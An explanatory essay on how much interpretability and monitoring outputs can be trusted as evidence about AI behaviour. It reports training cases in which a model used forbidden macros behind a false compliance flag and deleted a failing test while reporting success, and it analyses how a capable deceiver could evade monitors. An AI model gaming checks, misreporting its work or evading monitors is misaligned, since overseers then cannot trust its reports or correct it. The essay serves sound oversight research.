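# How far interpretability and monitoring outputs can be trusted as evidence about AI behaviour

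## What the tools report and what is inferred from it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Monitoring means checking what an AI system writes and does while it runs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use both to assess their models because behavioural tests can miss problems. A model can reach a right answer by a method its developers would not want, or behave well in a test because the prompt looks like a test.

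Each interpretability tool or monitor produces a readout, which may be a score, a label, a list of features or a passage of text about the model. The target claim is the statement about the model that someone infers from the readout. A tool can work exactly as designed and still produce a readout that doesn't support the target claim.

Many of the tools work on activations. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Activations hold intermediate results of the computation in a form people can't read directly.

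### A false flag in a training transcript

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's public account of how it tested a model) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an example of such an inference. During training, the model received a task that prohibited Python, scripts and macros, which are small programs that automate steps inside an application such as a spreadsheet. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it defined a variable, No_macro_used=True, that had no function. Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader, the person or program that scores a training task.

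Anthropic's researchers then examined the tokens of that line with an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The descriptions included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Descriptions at other tokens were about what the grader was likely to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the tool, presents the case as evidence that the model reasoned about a grader without ever putting that reasoning into words.

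Anthropic states the finding more strongly in its announcement for general readers than in the system card. The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the tool "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The system card adds that Anthropic did not test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected what it wrote. This caveat is important because the script alone shows that the flag is false, since the macros and the variable are in the same file, while the purpose comes from the verbalizer and nobody checked it.

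### From representation to disposition

At least four claims could rest on this readout, and they differ in strength:

- Presence: at the tokens of the flag, the activations contain information about a possible checker.
- Use: later steps of the model's computation draw on that information.
- Cause: the information is why the model wrote the flag, so that without it there would have been no flag.
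- Disposition: the model would try to mislead checkers on other tasks and in other settings, including after release.

A model can contain information about a checker without using it. A model that predicts text well picks up many facts about its context, and an instruction that forbids macros already suggests that somebody will check for them. Even if the model does use the information, something else may have caused the flag. The information might affect the wording of a comment or the choice of file format, while the flag comes from a habit the model learned from code that contains such markers. And if the information did cause the flag, the transcript still comes from training, where grading is normal, and the same model might never write such a line in a customer's spreadsheet. Anthropic describes the phenomenon as rare even in training.

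Each claim also needs different evidence. Researchers can establish presence by reliably extracting the information from the activation. To establish use or cause, they have to change the activation and observe what the model then does, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did by steering the model on some other prompts. Establishing disposition requires observations across many settings, so even thorough analysis of a single transcript is not enough.

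Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, draws a related distinction between statements by what could make them true: the input text, the hidden state, or the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends. A reader can check only statements about the input against the transcript. In the macro case, a reader can confirm the verbalizer's phrase about the task's "anti-macro" framing by looking at the instruction. The word "trick" describes the process, so the transcript cannot confirm it.

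People also make the opposite inference, that nothing is wrong because a readout contains nothing suspicious. The Mythos Preview system card describes a case where two tools gave different results. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, then reported success on the five without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's text referred to grading at roughly 10% of the tokens. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, showed a feature related to self-aware rule breaking during the deletion but none for awareness of a grader. An investigator with only the sparse autoencoder might have concluded that the model was not representing a grader. Anthropic's researchers trusted the verbalizer and suspected that their sparse autoencoder was too small to have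 learned the relevant feature. That is plausible, but the system card gives no further measurement that would settle which tool was right.

Monitors of ordinary text have the same weakness. Anthropic also used language models to classify the emotional tone of Mythos Preview's output in deployment, and found negative tone in only 1–2% of cases. Several users reported that the model had given up on a task and refused to resume it, but the monitoring had detected none of those episodes.

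### How each tool produces its readout

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look inside a network. A researcher can start from a concept and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or break the network into parts and then work out what each part does.

Probes belong to the concept-first approach. A researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A linear classifier, the usual kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the readout. The meaning of the readout depends heavily on the examples. Anthropic built its emotion probes for Mythos Preview from synthetic stories in which characters feel a specified emotion, and the company warns that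 the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the context, including the user. A high score for desperation therefore does not show whose desperation the model is representing. Probes also detect correlations, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but it does not show whether the model uses that information.

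A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective as the squared error ‖h − D(z)‖² plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁. The vector z lists how active each feature is, D turns that list back into an activation, and the penalty pushes most entries of z towards zero. This objective has no term for meaning, so features are labelled afterwards, when a person or another model examines the passages on which a feature is most active and names what they share. The label can be wrong even when the feature is real. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that a label may capture something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to, and then fail when the data change.

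In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and records the resulting change in output as the readout. Šekrst and Geld treat an example from a closely related method as the best available standard. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They suppressed a feature that they had labelled "Texas", put a California feature in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, there would have been no reason to expect that answer. Results like this are evidence about whether the model uses a feature and what the feature causes, at least for the prompt tested, but each prompt takes considerable effort.

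The verbalizer in the macro case is one half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both halves begin as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding (its input vector) and generates a few short passages of text. The activation reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, receives only that text and outputs a vector. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is now the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

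Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. They keep the text readable by first training both halves on summaries that another Claude model wrote, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting far from that style.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the NLA's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The initial training on summaries reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE compares vectors with vectors, so it does not directly measure how many sentences in a description are true, and some sentences about the input are demonstrably false.

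Šekrst and Geld go further, arguing that a description can pick out the right activation and still misstate what it does, because the reconstruction score depends on where the words move the vector, not on whether they are true. Denamganaï tested a related question on one publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as a generous stand-in for a human reader. The NLA's descriptions beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent alternatives that differed by a single false claim about the conversation, they won 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The study covers one model and tests only claims about the input, so it cannot show that the word "trick" was wrong, but it suggests that a good reconstruction score would be little help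 in deciding whether it was.

A question-answering activation oracle is also a language model that receives activations, but it answers a question the researcher chooses, such as whether the model under study is aware of being evaluated. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they know from the source text. The question itself can prompt a plausible guess, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to an unprompted description. Simple rewordings of the question also moved the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names.

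Two other kinds of monitor need no access to activations. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and flags signs of misconduct. It would have found no reasoning about graders to flag in the macro transcript. In the deletion transcript, it could have examined the model's statement that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. An action monitor examines commands, tool calls and changed files. A competent one, given the instruction and the script, could have caught the forbidden macros without inferring the model's motives, but one that only searched for a compliance marker would have passed the script.

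### Different models, the same readout

Researchers score these tools against ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the tool. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the tool flags anyway. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen case with the property higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

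All of these require someone to know the correct classification of each case. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for awareness of being tested, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They took that 4% as an approximate noise floor. But a model's belief about whether it is being tested can't be observed, so the figure depends on the assumption that real use involves little or no such awareness. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

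The central problem is that a readout does not determine what a model does, which makes the missing ground truth matter more. Two models that behave differently can give the same readout. Suppose two models both write the false flag, and their activations at that line contain the same information about a checker, so the verbalizer gives the same text for both. In one model, that information leads to the flag. In the other, the flag is a habit left over from training code, and the information has no effect. If every hint of a checker is removed from the task, the first model stops writing the flag and the second continues. An NLA cannot distinguish these models because it reads one layer at one token, and they differ in how the rest of the network produces the flag.

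Clean readings have the same ambiguity, because the model may contain nothing to find or the tool may have been applied in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example in a model deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced text about the scoring errors. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although their text often mentioned particular habits that the errors had encouraged.

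So it would be wrong either to take the verbalizer's text in the macro case at face value as a report of intent or to discard it. How much it should raise confidence that Mythos Preview was trying to deceive a grader depends on how much more often such text appears when a model is trying to deceive a grader than when it is not (the likelihood ratio). Neither frequency can be estimated from a single transcript.

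## When a readout counts as evidence

A readout is evidence for a target claim when the readout is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a comparative form of this rule in 1965 and called it the law of likelihood. The statistician Richard Royall later argued that the likelihood ratio also measures the strength of the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of that ratio the weight of evidence.

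The ratio fits into Bayes's theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying the odds before the readout by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after the readout = odds before × P(readout if the claim is true) / P(readout if the claim is false)

The strength of a flag as evidence depends on how much more often a monitor flags models that conceal misconduct than honest ones. Suppose, for example, that 5% of models conceal misconduct, and that the monitor flags 60% of those models and 2% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 300 of the 500 concealers and 190 of the 9,500 honest models. About 61% of the flagged models (300 of 490) are therefore concealers, compared with about 2.1% of the unflagged models (200 of 9,510).

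Now suppose the monitor flags only 3% of concealers and still flags 2% of honest models. It catches 15 concealers along with the same 190 honest models, so a flag raises the probability of concealment from 5% to only about 7%, and a clean reading lowers it from 5% to only 4.95%. This weaker monitor is still right about 93% of the time, because most models are honest and it passes nearly all of those. A program that printed "clean" for every model would be right 95% of the time.

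| Monitor | Concealers flagged | Honest models flagged | Probability of concealment after a flag | Probability of concealment after a clean reading | Readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% | 96.1% |
| Weaker | 3% | 2% | 7.3% | 4.95% | 93.3% |
| Always "clean" | 0% | 0% | no flags | 5% | 95% |

For the claim that a model is concealing misconduct, a flag from the stronger monitor has a likelihood ratio of 30 (60% divided by 2%), and a flag from the weaker one has a ratio of 1.5. Clean readings from the two monitors have ratios of 0.41 and 0.99, respectively. Every reading from the program that always prints "clean" has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

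The ratio also separates what the monitor contributes from what somebody believed beforehand (the base rate, here 5%). If one model in a thousand conceals misconduct, a flag from the stronger monitor raises the probability that the flagged model is doing so to about 3%. If 40% of models do, the same flag raises it to about 95%. People who disagree about how common concealment is can still agree that the flag multiplies the odds by 30.

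Good's logarithms let us add the weights of separate readings instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. On a base-10 scale, a flag from the stronger monitor has a weight of about 1.5 and a clean reading about −0.4, so it would take roughly four clean readings to cancel one flag. Adding the weights is valid only if the readings are independent, which they aren't when the monitors miss the same cases.

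### How often the readout appears when the claim is false

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that the strength of a convincing result as evidence usually depends on the denominator of the ratio. The denominator is how often a result looks equally convincing when the thing it appears to show is absent. The numerator is close to 1 and varies little, because real successes nearly always look convincing. For a flag, the denominator is the false-positive rate. For a clean reading offered as evidence of honesty, it is the share of concealers that also get a clean reading.

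When a readout is a specific piece of text, people tend to underestimate the chance that it would look convincing even if it were wrong. In the macro case, the verbalizer's phrase about a trick seems too specific to be an accident because it could have written so many other things. But the verbalizer may tend to write only a few things about lines of code that follow a prohibition. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of a system that seems to have a million possible outputs but in practice has about 50. If a real success looks convincing 90% of the time, an observer who counts a million possibilities will calculate a likelihood ratio of 900,000, when the actual ratio is 45. They call the difference, measured on Good's logarithmic scale, phantom evidence.

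They also point out that polishing a result cannot add evidence. Information about the target comes from the original measurement. Later processing can preserve or lose that information, but it can't add more unless it draws on another source of information about the target. A more fluent description of an activation is therefore no better as evidence about the model than the activation itself, although it may be much easier for a person to use.

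Hacking himself came to doubt that the same ratio always represents equally strong evidence. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, accepts the problem but argues that statisticians can solve it by calibrating the ratio. The doubt matters less when both frequencies come from the same known population, as in the example, because a ratio of 30 then multiplies the odds by 30. For real models, people usually have to estimate both frequencies from other models, and a ratio of 30 from one tool may deserve less trust than a ratio of 10 from another.

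### Reliability depends on the choice of cases

Philosophers have several accounts of when a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge, and these lead to different conclusions about the same monitor. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman leaves open how reliable it has to be.

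By this standard, trusting the weaker monitor's clean readings looks fine, since 9,310 of the 9,795 (95%) are correct. But trusting the program that always prints "clean" is almost exactly as reliable, because reliability in this sense can come entirely from the base rate. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives a medical example. If 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely reports it will be right nearly all the time, even if its outputs have little or no connection with who is ill.

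A reliabilist can object that 95% is the wrong figure because it averages over the wrong cases. That objection raises what philosophers call the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate it with a woman named Smith who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produced her belief can be described as vision, as recognising a leaf shape, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). All three descriptions are accurate, but they cover classes of cases with different success rates. They argue that until somebody says which class counts, reliabilism is "radically incomplete", because it has no implications about any particular belief.

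Monitors have the same problem, and its effect can be calculated. Suppose 5% of all models conceal misconduct, but 40% do in a smaller group whose training tasks rewarded cheating, and the model under examination belongs to that group. The weaker monitor's clean readings are right 95% of the time across the whole population but only 60% of the time within the smaller group, even though the monitor, the transcript and the reading are the same.

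The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reviews several replies. James Beebe proposed narrowing the class until no further statistically relevant division remains. Dutant and Olsson objected that this can reduce reliability to plain truth. With a monitor, for example, whether the model is concealing something is itself a relevant division, and once the cases are split that way, clean readings are right 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other. Goldman himself later replied that someone who watches a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots can conclude that her technique is fairly reliable without being able to specify it in detail.

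That reply works for basketball because the spectator sees every miss. People who rely on a monitor often don't see its misses, so they have to argue explicitly about which class to use. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest class for which there are data, and to divide it by any factor that is known before the reading and likely to change the error rate, such as the kind of task or the training method. This rule prevents a developer from quoting the general error rate for a model in a known high-risk group, though it doesn't solve the philosophical problem.

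Goldman also considered a world in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. As one solution, he tentatively suggested judging a process by its record in an environment that nobody has purposely manipulated. This gives the wrong result for monitoring, because a model that conceals misconduct is manipulating what the monitor receives. A record compiled from cooperative models therefore leaves out the cases the monitor is meant to catch.

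### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, published in 1981, concerns the individual belief instead of a success rate. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. The corresponding condition for a tool is counterfactual sensitivity: the tool would not have given this readout had the target claim been false. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" for the true-positive rate, which is a frequency over many cases.)

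If someone looks at a stopped clock at 8:14 and it happens to show 8:14, their belief about the time is true. It may even be justified, since clocks are generally reliable. But it isn't sensitive, because the clock would still have shown 8:14 at 8:15. The program that always prints "clean" fails for the same reason, since it would have printed "clean" even if the model had been concealing misconduct.

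Whether the stronger monitor meets this condition depends on the model being monitored. If the monitor reads the chain of thought, a clean reading is sensitive when this particular model would have written out its plan before misbehaving, because the monitor would then have flagged it. The reading is not sensitive if the model would have kept the plan out of its written reasoning. The 60% true-positive rate is an average over both kinds of model. Nobody can observe how an honest model would have concealed something, so in practice people rely on results from other models, which are useful only to the extent that those models resemble this one.

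Safety is a rival condition that Ernest Sosa, Duncan Pritchard and others have defended. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all the similar situations in which the person would still hold it. The stopped clock fails this condition too, because the person could easily have looked a minute later. The program that always prints "clean" contributes nothing to whether a belief based on its output is safe, which depends only on the model. If the model does nothing except correct spelling, concealment may be so far-fetched that the belief in its honesty is safe. If the model is a coding agent and similar training runs have produced models that cheat, the belief is unsafe even if it is true.

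Vandenburgh suggests one way to make safety more precise, which is to count an error as a nearby possibility if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. After a clean reading from the stronger monitor, the probability of concealment is 2.1%, so the belief that the model is honest is safe at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. The threshold is a choice, and it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

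Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested*, argue that safety and sensitivity have different roles and don't really compete. Safety helps decide which possible errors are relevant, and sensitivity describes what it takes for evidence to rule one of them out. This distinction applies well to monitoring. Judging whether a certain kind of deception is a realistic possibility for a model requires evidence about its training and circumstances, while judging whether the monitor would have caught it requires evidence about the monitor. Good evidence on one question can't make up for a lack of evidence on the other.

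### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges evidence for a claim by how severely the claim has been tested. A claim passes a severe test if the test reveals no error in it but very probably would have if there were one. In *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023), she welcomes the link that Gardiner and Zaharatos draw between her account and the sensitivity condition. Severity is close to sensitivity, but it comes in degrees and belongs to the whole testing procedure, so it doesn't require knowing how one particular model would have behaved. When a model gets a clean reading from the stronger monitor, the claim that it is honest has passed a test with a 60% chance of exposing concealment. That chance is 3% with the weaker monitor and zero with the program that always prints "clean".

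Jonathan Vogel raised a related puzzle against reliabilism. Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, without checking the tank any other way. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. One diagnosis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Roxanne carried out a "No Lose Investigation", one that could never have counted against the gauge. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats every unflagged model as honest and then reports that the monitor has never missed a model that was concealing something.

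Mayo's account also differs from the law of likelihood. Her *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2019) presents the law as an intuitively plausible logic of support and contrasts it with methods that consider how often a procedure leads to error. Her earlier post, *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), rejects it as an account of evidence. A well-known difficulty with the law is that people can invent a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen. After reading the verbalizer's text in the macro case, an investigator could propose that Claude Mythos Preview intended to deceive exactly the kind of checker the text mentions. This hypothesis has a high likelihood because it makes the text very probable. But the investigator wrote it to match the text, so the text could not have counted against it.

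Reporting only selected results creates a similar problem. Suppose an investigator runs 20 independent checks on a model, each as good as the stronger monitor, and reports only that one of them raised a flag. Taken alone, that flag has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of concealment to 61%. But the chance that at least one of the 20 checks would flag an honest model is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), and at least one would almost certainly flag a concealer. The likelihood ratio for at least one flag is therefore about 3, and the probability of concealment is about 14%.

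The likelihood ratio can handle this case if the investigator describes the evidence fully, so the example doesn't refute Royall. But it shows why a ratio is hard to interpret without a record of what else the investigator tried. Kamitani and Shirakawa likewise recommend that researchers report the ratio with the number of analyses they ran, since a large ratio does not by itself mean that a claim has passed a severe test. A clean reading is also weaker evidence if investigators repeated the test until the model passed.

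### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh's main argument is that people should trust a machine-learning system only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that accuracy alone doesn't put them in that position. His leading example comes from a study by DeGrave and colleagues of software that detects Covid in chest X-rays. The images of healthy and Covid patients came from different collections, which also differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The software learned some of these differences and did very well on test images from the same collections. DeGrave and colleagues then made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the software performed worse on them.

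If a team trains a monitoring probe on lies from one set of transcripts and honest answers from another, the probe may learn to tell the two sets apart instead of learning to detect lies. It will then be accurate on held-out transcripts from those sets, but its readings will not show whether a new model is lying.

Vandenburgh compares such outputs with bare statistical evidence. In a standard example from legal philosophy, one company operates 80% of the buses in a city and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but most people think a court should not hold it liable on that basis, because the 80% figure has no direct connection with this crash. The 95% base rate of honest models has the same weakness when used as evidence about a particular model, because it describes other models.

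Vandenburgh allows that some signs of a wrong feature are harmless. In his example, a program reports whether x is 0 or 1 by computing x + 0.3xy and checking whether the result is above 0.5. An interpretability tool would correctly detect that the irrelevant input y affects the calculation, but no value of y changes the answer. An investigator who finds that a monitor responds to an irrelevant feature should therefore change that feature and see whether the reading changes too.

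Reliabilists about computer models, whom Vandenburgh argues against, reply that wrong features matter only if they lead to errors in practice. This reply is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, since later tests will show which patients were ill, but it is weaker for a deception monitor. When a model successfully conceals deception from the monitor, the record looks the same as it does for a correct clean reading, so a long period of use without known errors may mean little. Robustness tests give information there that the accuracy record can't.

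Knowledge is a very demanding standard for deciding only what to do next. Vandenburgh connects knowledge with being entitled to stop inquiring and act on the output. A flag that raises the probability of concealment to 61% doesn't give anyone knowledge, but it is a strong reason to investigate.

### If a deceiver would look the same

The general sceptical argument about clean readings runs as follows:

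- A sufficiently capable deceiver would produce the same clean reading as an honest model.
- So a clean reading does not discriminate between honest models and deceivers.
- A reading that does not discriminate justifies nothing.
- So a clean reading gives no justification for believing that a model is honest.

The claim that a capable enough deceiver can evade a monitor is nearly true by definition, because a deceiver that gets caught wasn't capable enough. Mathematical proofs also show that some models with hidden behaviour cannot be told apart from models without it under certain kinds of examination. But the claim doesn't establish how many deceivers are that capable, or which tools they could evade. A model might keep its reasoning text free of anything suspicious but have no control over what a probe would find in its activations.

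The argument fails logically at the step to "does not discriminate". It infers that the monitor can't separate deceivers from honest models at all because it misses some deceivers. Suppose that of the stronger monitor's 500 concealers, 100 are capable and it never flags them, while 400 are ordinary and it flags 300 of those. A clean reading lowers the probability that a model is an ordinary concealer from 4% to about 1.05%. It raises the probability that the model is a capable concealer from 1% to about 1.05%, because removing the flagged models leaves the capable ones as a slightly larger share of the rest. Overall, the probability of concealment still falls from 5% to 2.1%.

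The clean reading is therefore evidence against concealment in general, but it is no evidence against concealment by a model that can defeat its monitors. How useful the reading is depends on the decision. It helps someone who wants to know whether a coding assistant is quietly deleting failing tests, but not someone who is worried only about a model that can defeat its monitors.

The remaining premise, that a reading which doesn't discriminate justifies nothing, resembles the claim that only sensitive beliefs can be justified. Sosa's best-known objection to requiring sensitivity for knowledge, from 1999, is the case of a man who drops a bag down the rubbish chute of his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would have believed the same thing if the bag had somehow caught on the way down, so his belief isn't sensitive, yet he seems to know where the bag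 is going. Sosa explains this by saying that the belief is safe, since bags in that chute don't easily get stuck. *A Defence of the Sensitivity Analysis of Knowledge* disputes this and argues that defenders of Nozick's view can answer all three of Sosa's counterexamples better than defenders of safety can.

Even if Sosa is right about the chute, his example supports trusting clean readings less than it first appears to. The man is confident because of what he knows about chutes. Suppose the basement also has a light that is always green, whether or not a bag has arrived. He may still know that the bag is there, but his knowledge doesn't depend on the light. Similarly, someone may have good reasons to believe that a model is honest even when the monitor can't tell honest models from dishonest ones, but those reasons come from elsewhere and the clean reading adds nothing to them. The sceptic's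 premise that the reading "justifies nothing" is therefore correct if it means that the reading itself contributes no support, and wrong only if it means that nobody could justifiably believe the model to be honest.

Another standard objection is that sensitivity violates closure, the principle that a person who knows something also knows what they can see follows from it. Suppose that if this model had concealed misconduct, it would have done so clumsily and the monitor would have flagged it. The belief that the model is not concealing misconduct is then sensitive. This belief implies that the model is not concealing misconduct in a way that defeats the monitor. But the belief in this second claim is not sensitive, because a model that defeated the monitor would also have got a clean reading. On Nozick's account, a person could therefore know that the model is not concealing misconduct without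 knowing that it is not concealing misconduct undetectably. Many philosophers have taken this as a reason to reject the account.

A clean reading can support a claim without supporting a consequence of that claim. In the example with 100 capable concealers, a clean reading raises the probability that the model conceals nothing from 95% to 97.9%, but slightly lowers the probability that the model isn't a capable concealer, from 99% to 98.95%. The second claim follows from the first and so remains more probable, which means nobody has to accept the first while doubting the second. But a developer that cites clean readings specifically against undetectable deception is relying on confidence it had before it ran the monitor.

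The most useful reply to the sceptic is that evidence can discriminate among the likelier alternatives without excluding every alternative. Zoo visitors can usually know that an animal is a zebra, even though they couldn't tell it from a skilfully painted mule. Vandenburgh uses this example, from Fred Dretske, to argue that a machine-learning system's vulnerability to an attack matters only if that attack is likely where people use the system. He describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. The detector is adequate where SARS is very rare, but where SARS is common, every Covid diagnosis it gives is unsafe, including the correct ones.

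The reply therefore works only if capable deception is rare, and clean readings can't show that it is. If none of the 500 concealers were capable and the monitor flagged 75% of them, a clean reading would lower the probability of concealment to about 1.3%. If all of them were capable, the probability after a clean reading would be about 5.1%, a little higher than before. The zoo visitor can dismiss painted mules because zoos have no motive to paint them and would find it hard to hide. Whether there are similar reasons to dismiss deception by a language model depends on what its training rewarded, what it can infer about its monitors and how well it can control their readings. This doubt affects a flag less, because a flag's weight as evidence depends on how often the monitor flags honest models, which developers can measure without having caught a capable deceiver.

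## Readouts that would appear whatever the model had learned

Researchers measure a monitor's false-positive rate by running it on honest models. Similarly, they can test a tool that reports what a model has learned by running it on a model that has learned nothing, which they can make by replacing the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones. A tool's result when there is nothing to find is its null baseline. It is used to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the readout if the model has learned nothing. If a readout is about as common on random models as on trained ones, it is hardly evidence that the trained model learned anything.

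### How a randomization test works

A randomization test measures the baseline in five steps:

1. Run the tool on the trained model and score the readout, for example by a probe's accuracy.
2. Scramble one thing that the target claim depends on, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the tool again from the beginning, including any training that the tool itself needs, and score the new readout.
4. Repeat with fresh random scrambles to see how much the baseline varies.
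5. Compare the original score with the scrambled ones.

Researchers have to refit the tool from scratch on the scrambled model. A probe trained on the real model's activations would usually fail on the scrambled model just because the activations look different, so almost any tool would pass the test without refitting.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the scrambled part made no difference. With B scrambled copies, the estimate is

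p = (1 + number of scrambled copies that score at least as high as the original) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained model has to beat all 20 to meet the usual 5% threshold.

A readout that survives did not depend on what the researcher scrambled. What follows from the test therefore varies with that choice:

| What the researcher scrambles | What stays intact | What a surviving readout did not depend on |
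|---|---|---|
| All of the model's weights | Architecture and input | Anything the model learned |
| All weights except the embeddings | Architecture, input and learned word vectors | Anything learned beyond the vectors for single tokens |
| The labels in the model's training data | Architecture, input and training method | The true relation between inputs and labels |
| The labels given to a probe | The model and its activations | The link between the activations and the property |
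| The directions in an SAE's dictionary | The model and the rest of the SAE | The directions that the SAE learned |

### Saliency maps and probes

The test became well known through research on image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map can help with debugging only if it changes when the weights change. They illustrated this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient-based explanation is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In separate tests on real networks, they randomized all the weights at once, successive layers cumulatively, and individual layers on their own.

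*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or training data, even though the methods did well on other measures. A method that mostly traces edges would behave this way, because it would outline the dog in a photograph whether or not the classifier could recognise dogs.

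These failures are open to dispute because the result of the test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing both a shape and a digit, and compared a model trained to name the shape with one trained to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, so it passed. But in a photograph of a single object, the correct map and an outline of the object may look much the same. *Playing the network backward* (2026) adds that similarity scores can stay high after randomization because it preserves the structure of the input and the scale of the activations.

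A probe can itself learn a task, so its high accuracy may reflect what it memorised rather than what the model had learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When selectivity is low, as Barez and colleagues explain, it is unclear whether the probe relied on the property being tested or on something irrelevant. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger ones of similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

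The control task's assumption that only the probe can learn random labels isn't quite true. Activations often make it easy to recover which word is present, and a probe can then map each word to its fixed random label. The task therefore measures both the probe's capacity and the information in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. This 20-point gap, its selectivity, made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

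### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs matter more for current language models, and people tend to read the labels on their features as concepts the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

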